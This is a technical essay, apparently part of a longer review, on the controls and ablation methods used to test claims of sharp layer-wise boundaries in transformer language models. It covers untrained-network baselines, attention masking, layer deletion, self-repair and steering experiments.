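| Early checkpoints | Did training create the jump, and when? | The jump is present at the start, or long before the model can do the task |
| Shuffled layer order | Does the order of depth matter? | Shuffled curves often contain an equally good step |
| Shuffled text | Does the jump need coherent input? | A jump attributed to grammar or meaning survives the shuffling |
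| Random labels | Could the probe have fitted any labels? | Accuracy on random labels jumps at the same layer |

An untrained network can reproduce one finding about a model but not another. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used untrained versions of three models to repeat a search for features that individual dimensions encode. None of the 175 targets reached the threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B, but a broader statistical pattern across the dimensions remained after randomisation. The control therefore has to use the same measurement as the boundary claim. Showing that an untrained model lacks readable features does not support a claim based on a jump in entropy.

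The untrained network also needs weights of a suitable size. A transformer with the usual starting weights often has a nearly uniform output, so a logit-lens curve may have very little room to fall. If training has made the weights larger, a second control whose random weights match the trained ones in overall size is useful.

Re-initialising one block is a more local test. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) re-initialised the feed-forward part of each block in a 12-layer GPT-2, one at a time, with everything else frozen. But a random block also corrupts the input to every later layer, so a jump might disappear for reasons unrelated to a boundary. Re-initialising blocks a few layers away from the suspected boundary gives a comparison.

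A gentler version moves the weights only partway back to their initial values. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) scored each component of a translation model by how far its weights could be moved back before translation quality dropped by more than a set amount. A researcher could move back the weights of the block at a proposed boundary in the same way and record whether the jump shrinks, moves or stays unchanged.

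Early checkpoints test both whether a jump is learned and whether it marks what it is said to mark. If a jump is said to mark the start of answer selection but appears at a checkpoint where the model still answers at chance, it must have some other cause. Cheng and colleagues' peak in intrinsic dimension grew during training and was absent on shuffled text, so it does better on these two controls than most published signals.

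Shuffling the text can't affect every measurement. A marker at the start of each prompt has the same vector whatever follows it, so a jump in its norm will remain after any shuffling. The fall in entropy that this vector causes will very probably remain too, and that would rightly count against reading the fall as a change in how the model processes language. For a claim about the first stage, detokenization, an effect that remains after shuffling is harder to interpret, because shuffling whole words keeps the pieces of each word together.

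If each example gets its own random label, a probe will score at chance on new examples at every layer, however powerful it is. For word-level tasks, a stricter control gives each word a fixed random label, so the probe can do well on new sentences by recognising the word. If accuracy on these labels also jumps at layer 15, the vectors have become easier to sort into arbitrary groups, and the jump on the real labels is only weak evidence about the property in the original claim.

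### Four controls on a three-phase claim

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* applied several of these controls in June 2026. The researchers averaged each prompt's token vectors at every layer of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and treated the sequence of averages as a path. They reported four findings, including a universal structure of encoding, elaboration and output preparation. They concluded that all four held up under random labels, random weights, shuffled layers and a change of projection method.

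The three-phase claim rests on the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, this was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. The researchers fixed the phases at those fractions of depth, so every model has three phases by construction. Their summary lists three phase transitions for each model, but three phases have only two boundaries.

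Most of the controls don't bear on this claim. The random-label control tests a different measure, which is how tightly prompts about animals, vehicles or emotions cluster. Shuffling the categories lowered its peak from 0.41–0.58 to 0.03 or less, which is good evidence that the models group related prompts. The projection control compares ways of drawing the path in two dimensions, but the similarities come from the full vectors, so the choice of projection couldn't have affected them.

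For the shuffled-layer control, the researchers permuted the saved states, not the layers of the running model. They report that this removed the steady rise in clustering with depth. That result was almost certain, because each layer's clustering score depends only on that layer's states, so shuffling only reorders the same scores. GPT-2 has 13 saved states, counting the embeddings, and a random ordering of 13 different scores rises steadily about once in six billion tries.

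In the remaining control, which used random weights, the similarity stayed above 0.92 at every layer. This shows that the trained profile is not inevitable. But the researchers used only one random network per model, and by the *Dead Salmons* formula a single control can't give a p-value below one half.

This control also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the random network's similarities are higher because its layers write far less, relative to the stream, than the trained network's early layers. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, the cosine similarity between the states before and after it is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A similarity above 0.92 then means that $r$ is below about 0.43, while the trained model's early values of 0.35 to 0.55 imply an $r$ between 1.5 and 2.7.

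Suppose instead that every random layer added a vector as long as the original embedding. The similarities would rise as the stream grew, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87 and so on. A low early phase followed by a high one can therefore come from accumulation alone, with every layer doing the same thing. This would not explain the drop in the last quarter. A better control would be a random network whose layers add as much to the stream as the trained layers do.

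Another of the four findings is that the two readings of an ambiguous word separate with depth. The evidence for this has a more basic problem, because the text gives a 5.6-fold separation in GPT-2, while the figure caption gives 6.5-fold and attributes it to "mock data".

### A signal that the causal mask produces

A study on the forum LessWrong, *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, shows how much a comparison with an untrained network can change the interpretation of a result. It tested a mathematical theory in which attention pulls token vectors together, first into temporary clusters and eventually into a single point. The main measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

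Clusters appeared in every trained model, but clustering was stronger in the untrained networks. In untrained GPT-2 Large the share levelled off at around 0.75, compared with 0.16 or less in the trained large models. The follow-up, *transformers resist their own architecture*, gave the random weights the same norms as the trained ones, and by layer 5 of 36 most pairs were above 0.9. The researchers conclude that the architecture drives tokens together and that training produces weights that counteract this.

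The ALBERT result matters most for boundary claims. This model runs one block repeatedly, so all its layers have the same weights. In the untrained version, the share of similar pairs reached 1.0 by about the third layer on every prompt. A plot would show an early, narrow and highly repeatable transition, even though the network has learned nothing and its layers are identical. The 0.9 cut-off probably makes the rise look more abrupt than it is, but a researcher who relied on this measure in a trained model would face the same problem.

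For a second measure, the researchers treated each head's attention pattern as a network of links between tokens and calculated its Fiedler value, which is near zero when the tokens fall into almost separate groups. Every head in GPT-2 scored close to zero on every prompt, which seemed to show that each one was routing information within clusters. But untrained GPT-2 Large also scored about 0.000, while untrained ALBERT scored about 0.97. The researchers attributed the difference to GPT-2's causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones and which ALBERT lacks, and they suspended their claim about GPT-2.

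ALBERT and GPT-2 differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't conclusive, but the effect of the causal mask can be worked out directly. Before calculating the Fiedler value, the researchers rescaled each attention matrix to make every row and column sum to 1. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row has a single non-zero entry, which must equal 1. The first column must also sum to 1, so its other entries must be zero. That leaves the second row with only its diagonal entry, which must also equal 1, and the same reasoning applies to each later row. The only matrix that meets the conditions therefore links each token only to itself. The rescaling pushes every causal attention pattern towards this complete separation, whatever the model has learned.

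The same control supported a finding in ALBERT, which has no causal mask. Some heads in the trained model had low Fiedler values, but none in the untrained model did, so training must have produced the separation.

### Why a gradual change passes every control

*Dead Salmons* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. The bar is even lower for boundary claims, because the main alternative to a sharp boundary is a trained model that changes gradually, and none of the six controls represents such a model.

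A model can pass all six tests without having a sharp boundary. For example, some measure might rise evenly over 15 layers because each layer does a little more of the same work. Untrained networks and early checkpoints would show no rise. Shuffling the layers or the text would destroy it, random labels would give a flat line, and re-initialising a block in the middle would disrupt it. These results would show that the change is learned, ordered and related to the input. To tell whether it is also sharp, a researcher needs to try the method on networks where the answer is known.

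### Networks with a known answer

Positive controls are networks built or trained to have a known structure. They can be used to measure how often a method finds a real step and how often it reports a step where there is a ramp, neither of which negative controls can provide. Suppose a method reports a step in 95% of networks that have one and in 30% of networks that have a ramp. If steps and ramps were equally common, a reported step would be correct 76% of the time. Reducing the 30% to 2% would raise that to 98%.

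*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights, so researchers can calibrate their methods on a model they fully understand. The paper compares current practice to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. The compiler's main limitation is that nobody is likely to build a full language model with it.

Compiled weights also look unlike trained ones, and InterpBench, a collection of test networks, was designed to narrow that gap. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how InterpBench's makers start from a compiled program and train a new transformer to carry out the same computation in the same components, which gives weights closer to those of an ordinary model. The paper adds that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit (the set of components that performs a task) for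 a real transformer.

Researchers have used these networks to test methods for finding and explaining circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 84 such circuits with 163 labelled components, or about two per circuit. Circuits this small probably can't represent a change spread over ten layers. Nobody appears to have used these networks to calibrate boundary detection, so the two error rates are unknown for every method covered so far.

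A calibration would need pairs of deeper networks that compute the same quantity, one in a single layer and the other in equal parts over ten layers. The researcher would run the full analysis on both without knowing which was which. This would take many pairs, because even if the method found no sharp boundary in any of 20 networks that compute the quantity gradually, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 17%.

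Looped transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly, offer a partial substitute at a more realistic scale. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes Huginn, which has two opening layers, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. With 16 repetitions, a prompt passes through 68 layers, and the known joints between these parts come after the 2nd and the 66th. If an analysis finds a one-time switch around layer 35, the cause must lie in the states, since the same four layers, with the same weights, run before and after it.

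A division in the architecture is not necessarily a boundary in processing, though. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that Huginn's attention doesn't go through mixing stages like those of any known ordinary model. Several other looped models repeat such stages within each loop. For one family, Parcae, the researchers also trained a version with the same number of parameters that runs its layers only once, and its stages matched those of the looped version. This kind of control could show whether looping itself creates or removes a boundary.

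An easier option is to implant a known change in the saved states of a real model. The researcher picks a direction and adds it to the states for half the prompts, with a strength that rises to its full value within a single layer in one version and over ten layers in the other. If the fitted widths don't distinguish the two versions, the method can't support a claim of sharpness on that model. This test calibrates only measures of what the states contain, because the model never computes with the implanted signal.

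## Blocking the flow of information from a chosen layer

Most of the measurements so far concern what a model's states contain. Blocking attention can show when the model needs a piece of information, because tokens exchange information only through attention. A researcher blocks attention to certain tokens from one layer onwards and repeats this with every layer as the starting point, which gives a curve of performance against depth.

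### Masking the context from a given layer

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) introduced this method, layer-from context masking, in the translation study used earlier as an example of fixed ends. They gave each model five example translations followed by a new sentence. The text was labeled only with "Q:" and "A:", so without an instruction the model had to infer the task and the target language from the examples.

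When token $i$ reads from an earlier token $j$, an attention head scores the pair by multiplying a query vector $q_i$ by a key vector $k_j$. The mask adds a term to that score:

$$q_i \cdot k_j + m_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is outside the context} \\ -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ is in the context} \end{cases}$$

The softmax then gives every context token a weight of zero. Sia and colleagues applied the mask in layer $\ell$ and all later layers, so the tokens of the new sentence and its translation received information from the examples only in the layers before $\ell$.

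BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, were close to zero when the mask started in the early layers. As the starting layer moved later, scores rose steeply, sometimes by more than 20 points for a single layer, and levelled off well before the end of the network. BLOOM 3B's scores levelled off around layers 15 to 20, later than the Llama models' and earlier than GPT-Neo's.

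The final version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, adds newer models and a second task, code generation. Llama 3.1 8B's performance levelled off around layer 16 when translating into French but around layer 13 when translating into English. On code generation, two StarCoder2 models improved steeply somewhere between layers 19 and 23, while Llama 2, which writes code poorly, improved only gradually.

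A plateau has no exact start unless the researcher defines one. For the first Llama models, Sia and colleagues put the start at layers 13 to 15 in one passage, and at layer 18 for French and 14 for English in another. In GPT-Neo, the large jumps came around layers 10 to 15, about ten layers before the plateau, so the plateau's location is weak evidence of how many layers the change takes.

The measure may also make the rise look steeper than it is. Once the first few words of a translation are French, the model can infer the language from its own output, so a modest improvement in predicting the first word could make the whole translation succeed. Measuring the logits for the first word alone would avoid this.

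The plateau shows that the other tokens have received enough information from the examples by that depth, but the intact model may continue to use the examples in later layers. When Sia and colleagues masked the new sentence as well as the examples, performance recovered at a much later layer, and in GPT-Neo and Llama it never matched that of the unmasked model.

### Making the tokens wait

Layer-from masking blocks the flow of information between tokens only in the later layers. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) blocked it in the early layers too, to find out how little communication between tokens a model needs to answer a problem such as "42 + 20 - 15" in a single output token. A model might add the first two numbers at the second number's token and pass on the subtotal, or each number might stay at its own token until the last token collects them all.

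To block the early layers, they used context-aware mean ablation (CAMA). It replaces the state of token $x_t$ after $L_{\text{wait}}$ layers with an average:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L_{\text{wait}})} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}' \sim P(\mathbf{x} \mid x_t)}\left[m(\mathbf{x}', t, L_{\text{wait}})\right]$$

Here $m(\mathbf{x}', t, L_{\text{wait}})$ is the state the model computes at position $t$ of a prompt $\mathbf{x}'$. The average covers prompts of the same form that have the same token at position $t$ but random numbers elsewhere. For the 20 in the example, the researcher would average over "7 + 20", "63 + 20" and so on. The average still reflects that 20 is the second number in a problem of this form, but it contains no information about the 42. The first number keeps its ordinary state, because only a fixed marker comes before it. The last token is the same in every prompt, so its average contains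 no information about any of the three numbers.

Attention-based peeking (ABP) controls the layers after the wait. For each token, the researcher lists the tokens it may read and sets all its other attention scores to $-\infty$. The complete procedure has three stages:

1. Apply CAMA to the first $L_{\text{wait}}$ layers, so that every token waits.
2. In the next $L_{\text{transfer}}$ layers, let the last token read every token. All other tokens may read only themselves and the marker at the start of the prompt.
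3. In the remaining layers, restrict the last token in the same way, and take the model's answer.

The start marker has to stay unmasked, because masking it ruined performance. It acts as an attention sink. If 90% of a head's attention went to the marker, masking it would multiply every other weight in that head by ten.

Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is accuracy on the prompts that the intact model gets right. On A + B + C in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, faithfulness stayed high for waits of up to 15 layers and collapsed at 16. After a 15-layer wait, two layers of transfer were enough for a faithfulness of 0.995.

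Mamidanna and colleagues count layers from 0, so a 15-layer wait covers layers 0 to 14, and layers 15 and 16 carry out the transfer. Their summary mentions 14 CAMA layers, but 14 is the index of the last waiting layer, and 15 layers wait in total. The layer numbers given below for this model also start at 0.

They then tested the same reduced network, with 15 waiting layers and two transfer layers, on other operations and on a newer version of the model.

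| Operation | Faithfulness, Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.312 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.887 | 0.779 |

The worst result is for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B. The intact model answers only 29.6% of these problems correctly, and Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that it may have no consistent method for them. The newer model's results fit that explanation, since it answers 97.7% correctly and the reduced network preserves nearly all of those answers. The explanation fits multiplication less well, because the intact Llama-3-8B gets 93.7% of these problems right but the reduced network loses 29% of the correct answers.

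The wording of the prompt matters even more. The reduced Llama-3-8B kept every correct answer on "The sum of A and B is". When the prompt was a line of Python or a two-sentence story about cookies, it kept at most 2% of them, although the intact model answered more than 99% correctly. These scores are for the complete reduced network, so the long wait, the brief transfer or both could have caused the losses.

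Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B showed no such clear edge. Performance on A + B held up reasonably well only for waits of up to about 11 layers, and the transfer took more layers. Mamidanna and colleagues chose nine waiting layers for both models, with seven transfer layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J. Faithfulness on addition was 0.620 for Pythia and 0.647 for GPT-J. The intact models answer fewer than 60% of these additions correctly, and this weak performance may make the edge less clear, as with Llama 2 on code.

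### What the collapse establishes

The result for Llama-3-8B is among the clearest abrupt effects at a single layer, because one extra layer of waiting makes near-perfect accuracy collapse. Accuracy has to fall somewhere, since the last token can't add numbers it never receives, but it doesn't have to fall over so few layers. However, accuracy depends only on the top answer, so the correct answer's margin could have been shrinking for several layers before the collapse.

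Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, blocked attention in the later layers of the same model, on sums of two numbers below 1,000. Setting the output of attention to zero in blocks 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about 0%, but setting it to zero only in blocks 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more. Yan's text and table differ by one layer, apparently because one counts from 0 and the other from 1. If the table counts from 1, its block 17 is layer 16 in *All for One*, the last layer of the transfer.

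These experiments show how late the transfer can start. On short sums in this model, information about the numbers has to start reaching the last token by layer 15, and the transfer can finish at layer 16. The experiments don't show when the model computes the answer. With the logit lens, the correct answer didn't regularly reach the top three until around layer 24.

Mamidanna and colleagues call the reduced network both sufficient and necessary in their published abstract. Its sufficiency shows that Llama-3-8B can do without the blocked communication, but the intact model might still use it. The evidence for necessity comes from a separate test on the intact model, in which they let the last token read only itself and the start marker, restricting one layer at a time. This caused a large drop on every operation at layer 15 and a drop on all but two at layer 16.

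The drops are stronger evidence because this block leaves other routes open. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which used a similar block in vision-language models, notes that tokens between the question and the answer can still pass on information from earlier tokens. In Llama-3-8B, neither this indirect route nor compensation by later layers made up for the loss.

The attention heads also behave alike in the two networks. On A + B + C, removing the 59 least important of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 left accuracy at 95.5% in the reduced network and 98.8% in the intact one. The same five heads remained in both networks, and removing them as well brought accuracy below 1%. Three of the five attend mainly to the first, second and third number respectively.

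But the single-layer test also showed a difference between the intact model and the reduced network. Blocking layer 13 harmed A − B − C in the intact model, yet the reduced network scores 0.995 on this operation even though layer 13 is one of its waiting layers. The intact model therefore depends on something at layer 13 that is unnecessary in the reduced network. Layers 15 and 16 are necessary in both, but the long wait occurs only in the reduced network.

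*Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) provides some separate evidence that the model calculates at the last token. It found that the final result of some mixed arithmetic expressions depends on intermediate results that the model generates there.

### A boundary that only one ablation reveals

Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of making the tokens wait:

- copying each token's original embedding past the waiting layers
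- averaging over prompts made of random tokens instead of arithmetic problems
- letting each token read only itself and the start marker
- running each token through the layers on its own, with only the start marker before it

All four gave a faithfulness of zero. Someone who had tried only these would have concluded that the tokens can't wait for 15 layers.

A success with CAMA is stronger evidence than a failure. CAMA's averages contain no information about the other numbers in the prompt, so a model that still adds them correctly can't have needed to exchange them in the waiting layers. An artefact is unlikely to produce hundreds of correct sums. A failure could mean that the model needed the missing information, but it could also mean that the replacement states were unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The evidence for the long wait is a success, so the four failures don't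 undermine it.

The collapse at 16 layers is a failure, and on its own it could be an artefact of averaging. The single-layer test makes this less likely because it uses no averaging and also points to layer 15.

The four failures narrow the claim to the particular numbers, which don't have to move between tokens for 15 layers even if other information does. CAMA takes its averages from prompts in which information moved between tokens normally, so the averages include whatever the early layers compute about the form of the problem. The last two alternatives keep that information from reaching the tokens. Replacing CAMA with ABP at or before layer 6 also harmed performance.

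A further test would replace each token's state with the state of the same token in a single other problem. That state is normal but carries information about the wrong numbers. If the model still answered correctly after a 15-layer wait, the result would not depend on averaging.

Different ablations can also disagree because they test different things. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the states of all tokens except the last in three 32-layer models that were answering questions about capital cities. In one version, they froze these states at a given layer, so the last token could still attend to them but they no longer changed. This did little harm from about layer 15 onward. In two other versions, they scrambled the states or replaced them with random vectors, which did little harm only from about layers 20 to 25 onward. Both results could be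 right, since the other tokens may need no further processing after about the middle of the model, while the last token continues to attend to them for another five to ten layers.

Some of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results are harder to reconcile with the Llama-3-8B work. On single-digit arithmetic in Llemma-7B, accuracy rose steadily, with no clear jump, as the scrambling or random replacement moved to later layers. Skipping attention from a chosen layer onwards reduced accuracy to chance in all cases, whereas Yan could remove it from the last 15 blocks with almost no loss. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped the normalisation before attention. A claim about where a model stops needing attention should therefore name the ablation as well as the model and the task.

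### Blocking from both directions

A block on information flow can extend from the first layer upwards or from the last layer downwards. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) used both directions to find which layers are involved when a compressed text harms accuracy. The researchers optimised a single vector until a frozen model could reproduce a whole passage from it, then placed the vector before the original passage in a multiple-choice test. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, from 61.9% to 40.8%.

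Blocking attention to the vector in more and more layers, starting from the first, restored normal accuracy once the first several layers were blocked. Starting from the last layer instead had little effect until the block reached those same early layers. Both results indicate that the harm comes from the early layers, though Tarasov and colleagues describe the difference between the two directions as an asymmetry. The late layers nevertheless place the most attention on the vector. The pattern was the same in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

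When the directions disagree, how they disagree is informative. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, numbered from 0, and can do a task only if it reads a certain token. Consider the layer at which a growing block first makes the model fail.

| Layers in which the model must read the token | Failure when blocking upwards | Failure when blocking downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Layer $r$ only | $r$ | $r$ |
| Both $p$ and a later layer $q$ | $p$ | $q$ |
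| Either $p$ or a later layer $q$ | $q$ | $p$ |
| Any $n$ of the $L$ layers | $L - n$ | $n - 1$ |

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is an example of the second row. It examined how a trigger in the prompt makes a 32-layer model switch language, and found that layers 0 and 17 were both critical. Growing the block in only one direction would have missed one of them. The trigger's signal never recovered when the block grew upwards from layer 0, and it weakened gradually until layer 17 when the block grew downwards from the last layer.

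Growing the block can also make separate regions look like one long change. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a moving window instead. They had the 36-layer Qwen3-8B copy a name from its prompt, but let it read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. Windows in the first half of the model never worked. With eight-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, and with larger windows, it began rising much faster there. For windows of 8 and 10 layers, success then fell steeply around layer 24 and partly recovered near the end, which suggests that one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end are involved. Blocking eight-layer windows identified the same two groups. To block reading, they set the relevant attention weights to zero after the softmax, which left the other weights unchanged.

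The size of the window matters because several layers may read the same information. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) found that blocking any single layer did not reproduce the effect of blocking four together. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocked all later layers to match the logit lens, which also skips them, but acknowledges that a window might have recovered more accuracy.

Even a narrow window that works locates the boundary only if windows elsewhere fail. He and colleagues also blocked information from flowing from the name to the words around it, which often prevented exact copying. Restoring this flow in just two layers helped substantially, whether in layers 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. Llama-3-8B's arithmetic depends on more specific layers. Across all the combinations of waiting and transfer that Mamidanna and colleagues tried on A + B + C, performance stayed high only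 if the transfer included both layer 15 and layer 16.

Blocking upwards and blocking downwards can't, on their own, distinguish a brief transfer in the middle of the network from one spread evenly over all of it. Suppose each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers carried an equal share of the information, and the model needed any 17 of them. Blocking upwards would then cause an abrupt collapse at layer 15, and blocking downwards would cause one at layer 16. The real model fails at those same layers. Blocking both ends at once, as in the last row of the table, does distinguish the two cases. It leaves the last token only two layers in which to read the numbers, far fewer than 17, and the model still keeps 99.5% of its correct answers.

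## Removing, swapping and overwriting layers and their states

Blocking attention stops tokens from exchanging information but leaves every layer in place. Researchers can also delete or reorder layers, or they can push the states that pass between layers in a chosen direction or overwrite them. These methods have produced both very flat depth curves and some of the sharpest ones.

### Deleting and swapping layers

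The simplest experiments of this kind led to the four-stage hypothesis. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their top predictions, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

Most of the damage came from changing layers at the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, so the 72–95% range can't include that layer. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

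This is better evidence that the layers at the ends are special than that there is a boundary in the middle. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, and that the rest of the network can't identify the current token without it. That would make the first layer unusual regardless of where the later stages begin and end. A boundary in the middle would more likely produce a bump in the swap curve where the first layer of the later stage runs before the last layer of the earlier one.

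The lack of a clear bump doesn't count strongly against a boundary either. Let $f$ and $g$ be what two neighbouring layers add to the stream, and let $J_f$ and $J_g$ describe how each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. To a first approximation, the two orders give

$$\text{normal: } h + f(h) + g(h) + J_g f(h)$$
$$\text{swapped: } h + f(h) + g(h) + J_f g(h)$$

The results differ only in the last term, which measures how much the second layer responds to what the first has just written. A swap therefore tests whether neighbouring layers depend on each other, not whether they do the same kind of work. Swapping two layers with entirely different functions can be harmless if neither uses the other's output, but swapping two layers that carry out successive steps of one task can't.

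Lad and colleagues did find a contrast in the middle of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL when they compared a moved layer's output with that of the layer whose place it had taken. In the second stage, the output of an MLP moved one place earlier was closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. This similarity fell sharply about halfway through the model. Lad and colleagues interpret the fall as the separation between stages 2 and 3, but don't report its width. In the second half of the model, the attention heads' outputs became nearly unrelated to those of their neighbours in Pythia, but more similar to them in GPT-2.

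Repeating layers also has different effects in the two halves of a model. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice, and the final prediction became more concentrated when the block came from the second half. Because the block spans five layers, this test can't locate even an abrupt change to within a layer or two.

### How later layers compensate

A deletion curve can also be flat because later layers compensate for the missing one, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then compared the resulting fall in the top token's logit with the layer's original direct contribution to that logit.

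For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least that large, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. In the examples, a later attention layer increased its own contribution, and later MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it by less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

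*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help the model predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

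To see what this does to a depth curve, let $c_l$ be what layer $l$ contributes and $r_l$ the fraction that later layers restore when a researcher removes it. The measured effect is then

$$e_l = c_l(1 - r_l)$$

Suppose the contribution doubles from 1 to 2 at layer 16, and compensation rises there from 40% to 70%. The measured effect is 0.6 on both sides of that layer, so compensation hides the sharp change in contribution. If the contribution instead stays at 1 and compensation drops from 70% to 10% at layer 24, the measured effect jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 even though the contribution has not changed.

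Compensation necessarily varies with depth, because only later layers can compensate for a removed layer. Few remain near the end of the network, so a layer there would appear more important than an equally important layer earlier on. This could account for some of the damage that Lad and colleagues found in the last layers. Compensation could also explain why removing layer 17 of Llama3-8B does more harm than removing layer 19, if later layers replace the work of layer 19 more easily.

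Some compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than from attention heads or MLPs. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single attention heads and found that this normalisation often made up for part of the lost contribution. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual-stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3, which offsets the removal of a head that contributed 0.3. The paper gives a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

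The choice of ablation affects the size of this artefact. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, normalisation scaled up the remainder on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zeros. For another head, zeroing the output could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. They therefore advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. Lad and colleagues used zero ablation to keep their deletions comparable with their swaps.

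Holding every later component at its usual output prevents those components from compensating for the change, so comparing the curves with and without this step shows whether compensation creates a jump. But this step also removes the layer's normal influence on later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large effects on the output but almost no direct ones, so this check is of little use for testing a boundary in the first part of a network.

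### The same ablation can be a different dose

Ablations also differ in how far they push a component from its normal state. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on a common scale. They used pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on the other, setting it to $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

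A neuron's normal activation is a dose of +1, its activation on the other statement is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. If the normal activation is 3 and the other is 1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which overshoots a full swap. If they are 1 and −1, setting it to zero gives a dose of 0, which only removes the difference between the statements. Ablation therefore moves the first neuron three units from normal and the second only one, although both neurons' activations differ by 2 between the statements.

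This matters for depth curves because average activations change from layer to layer. No single number measures the size of an intervention on a whole layer, but zeroing layer 17 may still be a much larger intervention than zeroing layer 16. A jump in the curve between them could then reflect the size of the intervention instead of the layers' importance.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the size of the intervention to see how later components respond. In four models, they found one or two neurons that together carry a little over half of the true-or-false answer. They moved these neurons part or all of the way from their normal values to their values for the other statement. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the size of the move. Lines fitted to the results at three sizes predicted the results at two others with a median error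 of 9% of each direction's range.

On this account, most of the later components that compensate for an earlier one were already opposing it before it failed, and their opposition weakens as its signal does. Gong and colleagues instead describe backup heads as dormant until the primary heads disappear. Complete removal alone can't distinguish the two accounts, but partial ablation could. If a researcher removed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of a component, proportional compensation would change the effect steadily, while a true switch would produce a jump at some strength.

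### Steering the question or the answer

Deleting a layer tests whether the model needs it, while steering tests which token's state controls the answer at that depth. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compares the effects of steering two kinds of token in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The main task had 144 prompts of the form "Four months from January is", covering every combination of 12 intervals and 12 starting months.

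The first intervention changes the question. To turn January into February at some layer, it subtracts that layer's average state for the January token from its average state for the February token, and adds the difference to the January token's state. It changes the interval in the same way. The second intervention changes the answer. It groups the last token's states by the month the model predicted, and adds the difference between two group averages to the last token's state.

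The effect of each intervention was measured by how far it shifted the logit margin from the old answer towards the new one. Steering the question had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of layers, and steering the answer had the larger effect in the last third. The same pattern appeared with days of the week and with hours on a clock.

This design resembles a double dissociation in neuropsychology. If one patient loses speech but keeps memory, speech might be the more fragile ability. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes that explanation much less likely. Similarly, steering the answer works in the late layers, so if steering the question stops working there, the reason can't be that those layers can't be steered at all.

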